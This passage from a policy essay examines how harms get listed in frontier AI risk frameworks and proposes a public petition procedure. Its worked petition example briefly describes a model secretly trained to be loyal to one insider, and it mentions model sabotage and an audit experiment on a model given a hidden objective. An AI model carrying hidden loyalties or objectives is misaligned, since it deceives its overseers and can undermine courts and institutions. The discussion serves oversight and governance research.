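4. **Power to change the list.** If the objection is sound, somebody can change the list or order the body to reconsider.

None of the current arrangements meets all four.

| Arrangement | Reasons for omissions | Who can object | Deadline for an answer | Who can change the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | For a few harms | Nobody has a right to | None | The company |
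| California's SB 53 | Only for changes to a framework | Anyone, but only on which companies the law covers | None | The legislature |
| EU scientific panel | Developers report to the AI Office, mostly in private | The panel, by majority vote | Two weeks | The Commission can act on one model, but an alert doesn't change the Code |
| British parliamentary committees | None required | Anyone can send evidence to an inquiry | Two months, for the government's reply to the committee | Government and Parliament |

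### California's annual review

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) partly meets the first requirement. A large developer must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company would therefore have to explain why it dropped cyberattacks from its framework, but not why it had never listed a particular harm. When developers release a model, they must also tell people how to contact them, but they have no duty to reply.

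The act also requires a yearly review of some of its definitions, but the definition of catastrophic risk is not among them, so the review is not a way to correct the list of harms. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* limits the review to three terms that determine which companies have to comply: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

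The California Department of Technology, which carries out the review, has to consider input from "academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities". It can consider input from others, but the list doesn't mention civil-society groups or people harmed by AI. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, anyone could send comments through an online form until 1 June 2026. The form had a section for each of the three terms and one for optional input, where people could have objected to the 50-death threshold, but the department had no instruction to act on such objections.

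Its first report is due on 1 January 2027 and can only make recommendations, which the legislature can ignore. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the three definitions directly. Restoring that power would make it quicker to bring new companies under the law, but it wouldn't affect which harms count unless lawmakers added "catastrophic risk" to the terms under review.

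Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for being hard to update, though it notes that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. Congress passes far fewer, so a mistake in a federal copy of SB 53 could last much longer.

### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

The EU has the tightest deadline. The European Union's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024) lets a panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The European Commission's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025) gives the office two weeks to process a complete alert. The office then either closes the alert or uses its powers, such as demanding information from the developer or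 evaluating the model.

Only the panel can send an alert, and at least a simple majority of its members should agree to it, according to a passage reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. A rights group would have to persuade those members first. An alert also concerns a particular model. If the panel showed that one company's model was rejecting minority job applicants on a large scale, the AI Office could act against that company, but discrimination would still not be on the Code of Practice's mandatory list for other companies.

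The panel's scope may be fairly broad. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026, and since a special meeting on 9 October they have contributed to the questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes discussions on 23 November about what the panel should work on first. One area was "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks", which is broad enough to include discrimination. Members can also propose topics, so for now a campaigner with good evidence about an unlisted harm would probably do best to take it to a panel member.

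### Petitions to regulate a chemical

American chemicals law comes much closer to meeting the four requirements. Under section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, anyone can petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to start making a rule about a chemical. The petition must set out the facts that make the rule necessary. The EPA then has 90 days to grant or deny it, and must publish its reasons for any denial. If the agency denies the petition or misses the deadline, the petitioner has 60 days to sue. Where the petition asks for a new rule, the judge looks at the evidence afresh and doesn't defer to the agency.

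In November 2016 a coalition that included Food & Water Watch and the Fluoride Action Network asked the EPA to ban adding fluoride to drinking water. The agency refused in early 2017, and the groups sued. In September 2024, after a two-phase trial, a federal judge in California found that fluoride at the level typical in American water posed an unreasonable risk of lowering children's IQ. The judge ordered the EPA to take some regulatory action but let it choose what kind. The EPA appealed in January 2025.

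The case shows that outsiders with few resources can force a powerful agency to defend an omission in public. But the ruling came almost eight years after the petition, and a judge had to settle a scientific dispute. A federal review had concluded with moderate confidence that fluoride at about twice the usual American level is linked to lower IQ, and experts disagreed about what that meant for ordinary tap water.

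### MetLife's challenge

The insurer MetLife went to court for the opposite reason, to get off a list. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which can designate a company as a risk to the whole financial system and so place it under stricter supervision. The council must give the company written reasons and offer it a hearing, and the company has 30 days after a final decision to challenge it in court.

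The council designated MetLife in December 2014. In March 2016 a federal judge overturned the decision on two main grounds. The council had said in its guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. It had also refused to consider what the designation would cost the company. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018.

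MetLife won largely because the council had published its criteria and then departed from them. OpenAI and Meta also publish criteria, so an outside body could similarly check whether the companies apply them consistently.

But only the designated company had a right to challenge the council's decision. Someone who thought the council had overlooked a dangerous company had no equivalent right. If only developers could challenge an AI regulator's list of harms, they could get harms removed but nobody could get one added, so the list would tend to shrink. The chemicals law avoids this by letting anyone ask for a new rule.

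### Written reasons and outside review

SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored the twelve company frameworks, also proposes that a developer leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*). The developer should then document its reasons.

Requiring scientific agreement may be too strict, because researchers disagree about most risks from AI and developers would have to include nearly all of them. Scientists also can't settle some of the disagreements, such as whether a bloodless coup is as bad as an attack that kills a thousand people. A more modest rule would have each developer take a common list, such as the 24 narrower risks in the MIT repository, and write a paragraph on each risk it leaves out, naming the test that risk failed. This would take a few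 pages. If OpenAI had done this for persuasion in 2025, its critics would have known whether to argue about severity, speed or measurement.

Outside reviewers could look for gaps in those reasons. At present they mostly assess whether a company is right about the harms it has listed. Campos and colleagues want outside teams to test models without being limited to fixed categories, and want developers to promise not to suppress the teams' findings. Such testing is a good way to discover unexpected abilities, but it is less likely to uncover a harm that depends on who buys the model, such as surveillance by a government customer. Reviewers should therefore also have to name any plausible threat models that are missing.

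The choice of who qualifies as a reviewer will affect which harms reviewers notice. The AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, and California's SB 813 sets up a system for certifying organisations that verify AI. If regulators accept only specialists in biology and cybersecurity, the reviewers will probably overlook the same harms as the developers.

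### Thresholds set by elected bodies

Campos and colleagues, like the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, think that public authorities should decide how much risk is acceptable. They give the example of aviation, where American regulators, not aircraft makers, decided that a catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. For AI, they suggest that a limit might at first combine a described event with a probability, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

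Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities for AI as reliably as engineers can for aircraft parts. An official limit would still be useful, because companies now make the same judgement without stating it. If the limit were stated, Members of Parliament could argue about whether 10% was far too high.

*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes dividing the work between regulators and developers, based on bank stress tests. Before the 2008 crisis, banks devised their own test scenarios. Afterwards, the Federal Reserve wrote common scenarios, and the banks used their own models to work out how they would fare. For AI, regulators would choose the categories of harm, including persuasion, and define levels of risk for each. Developers would have to evaluate their models for every category, so a company could no longer avoid testing for a harm by leaving it off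 its list.

Elected bodies tend to exempt governments' own actions, so people also need a way to raise harms such as state surveillance without relying on the government in power.

### What happened when companies and governments asked the public

Several companies and governments have asked members of the public about AI. The trials vary a good deal in size and in what they changed:

| Project | Participants | Subject | Result |
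|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | An experimental model, and later one new principle for Claude |
| Meta and Stanford University, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | How chatbots should behave | Published findings |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lot | AI policy in the EU | Advisory recommendations |
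| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 people worldwide | How models should answer contested questions | Some changes to the Model Spec |

Anthropic's project is the best documented. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned the most popular statements into a set of principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own, and trained a small model on them. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to those it used for Claude 3.

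None of the four projects asked which harms should be able to stop a release. In a separate exercise that came closer, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with OpenAI in 2023 to have 1,000 Americans rank risks from AI. Participants were particularly worried about people relying too heavily on technology they don't understand. OpenAI published its first framework that December without a category for this risk. It may have had good reasons for leaving the risk out, but it was not required to explain them.

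California has gone further than most governments in inviting the public to discuss AI. In May 2026 it opened an AI discussion on its online programme, Engaged California, to every resident. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), three themes had the strongest support: making AI companies accountable for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant suggested testing models for bias before their release. Neither bias nor environmental damage fits SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The state says the recommendations will help guide its policy, but the announcement sets no deadline for officials to respond. Participants also volunteered, so the results may not represent Californians as a whole.

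Choosing participants by lot avoids that problem. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. That independence would be most valuable for surveillance and military use, where governments have an interest in what counts as catastrophic. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to include citizens' deliberation in international AI governance, published recommendations in July 2026 for the UN's next Global Dialogue on the subject.

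The influence of a citizens' assembly depends on what decision-makers have promised to do with its conclusions. Ireland's parliament agreed in advance to respond to an assembly of 99 members, whose recommendations on abortion led to a referendum in 2018. No AI company has promised to respond to an assembly on which harms it should count as catastrophic.

### Which harms the public ranks highest

Surveys suggest that the public's list would look quite different from the companies'. The Pew Research Center published a comparison in 2025 of 5,410 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts. These are the shares who were extremely or very concerned about each harm:

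| Harm | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

None of these has a threshold in the four main company frameworks. But Pew didn't offer biological weapons as an option, so its results can't show whether people worry less about those weapons. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, also published in 2025, compare people's concerns more directly. The 10,800 participants, from the United States and Britain, were more concerned about AI's immediate harms than about existential risks, even after reading headlines about those risks.

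Worry is a poor measure of danger, because people tend to think more about familiar problems than about disasters that have never happened, and few have any reason to know how hard it is to make a virus. Dropping biological weapons from a framework because few poll respondents worried about them would be a mistake. Surveys are better suited to deciding which omissions need an explanation. If more than half of adults are very concerned about biased decisions, developers should at least have to say publicly why bias isn't on their list of catastrophic harms.

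Britons also seem to want someone other than the companies to make the final decision. In a survey of about 3,500 people, published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

### A petition from filing to decision

Suppose a group that defends democratic institutions wants Anthropic's policy to cover models that are secretly loyal to one person. The group can write to the company today, but Anthropic doesn't have to answer. With a procedure modelled on the chemicals law, the case might go like this:

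1. **Day 0.** The group files its petition. It gives a threat model: a senior insider changes a model's training so that it favours them, a government comes to rely on the model, and the insider uses it to get around the courts. The group doesn't ask for a threshold that would stop a release. It asks Anthropic to make secret loyalties a formal research topic and to have outside auditors test for them every year.
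2. **Day 15.** Anthropic confirms that the petition is complete and publishes it. Anyone can comment for the next 30 days.
3. **Day 90.** Anthropic has to answer. In this example it refuses, because nobody can measure the risk reliably and its internal rules already restrict what insiders can do.
4. **Day 150.** This is the last day for the group to appeal to an independent panel.
5. **Day 240.** The panel rules on the appeal.

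Like the judge in MetLife's case, the panel would ask whether the company had applied its criteria consistently. It wouldn't have to decide how likely a coup is. Anthropic's answer about measurement would be weak, because the company already has a threshold for sabotage by misaligned models, which is also hard to measure. The group could also cite a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. This suggests that auditors can look for hidden loyalties if the company gives them enough access.

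The answer about internal rules would also be incomplete, because Anthropic hasn't firmly committed to stopping its own leaders from getting around those rules. The panel could therefore find both reasons inadequate and give Anthropic 30 days to add the research topic or offer a better reason. The whole case would take about nine months.

California could create this procedure by amending SB 53, which already lets the attorney general seek fines from developers. The EU could set up a simpler version without a new law, since developers that signed the Code of Practice already have to consider relevant information from the AI Office. The AI Office could accept petitions, publish them and pass the good ones on to developers.

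### Secrecy, delay, expertise and organised interests

Developers could object that their reasons contain dangerous or commercially valuable information, which is sometimes true. For example, a company might leave out nuclear weapons because of a classified assessment. But a statement that coups are too hard to measure would not help an attacker. SB 53 already has a workable rule for the difficult cases. A developer can redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Reviewers with the right clearances could read that text.

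Delay is a more serious objection when models improve within months. The fluoride case took so long mainly because of the court proceedings, and a panel that checked only the company's reasoning should be much faster than a trial about toxicology. Anthropic has published a new version of its policy about every four months, so an answer within 90 days would usually arrive before the next version. Releases could also continue while a petition was pending. The workload would be modest. A company that received 100 petitions a year and spent two weeks of one person's time on each would need about four full-time staff.

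The objection about expertise is right about some questions, such as whether a model would help someone make a virus, which a citizens' assembly can't judge. But experts have no special authority on how many deaths make a catastrophe, or on whether a stolen election is as bad as a billion dollars in damage. A good procedure would leave the technical questions to scientists and let elected bodies or assemblies decide how bad each harm is, with scientists as witnesses.

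Organised interests would be the hardest to keep in check. Companies have more lawyers than charities do, and could file petitions to remove harms or pay other groups to file them. Petitioners should therefore have to disclose their funders, and the standard of evidence for removing a harm should be at least as high as for adding one. The EU's Advisory Forum has tried to balance its leadership. Uuk reports that one of its two chairs represents non-commercial views and the other, who is from a Portuguese AI analytics company, represents commercial ones. Choosing an assembly's members by lot makes it harder to fill with allies, though the organisers still choose the question and the expert witnesses.

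Advocacy groups can distort the process too, because they file petitions about the harms they already work on. People who never learn that a model harmed them won't file a petition, and may not belong to a group that would file one for them. The panel should therefore be able to open a case itself when incident reports, research or surveys point to a harm that nobody has raised.
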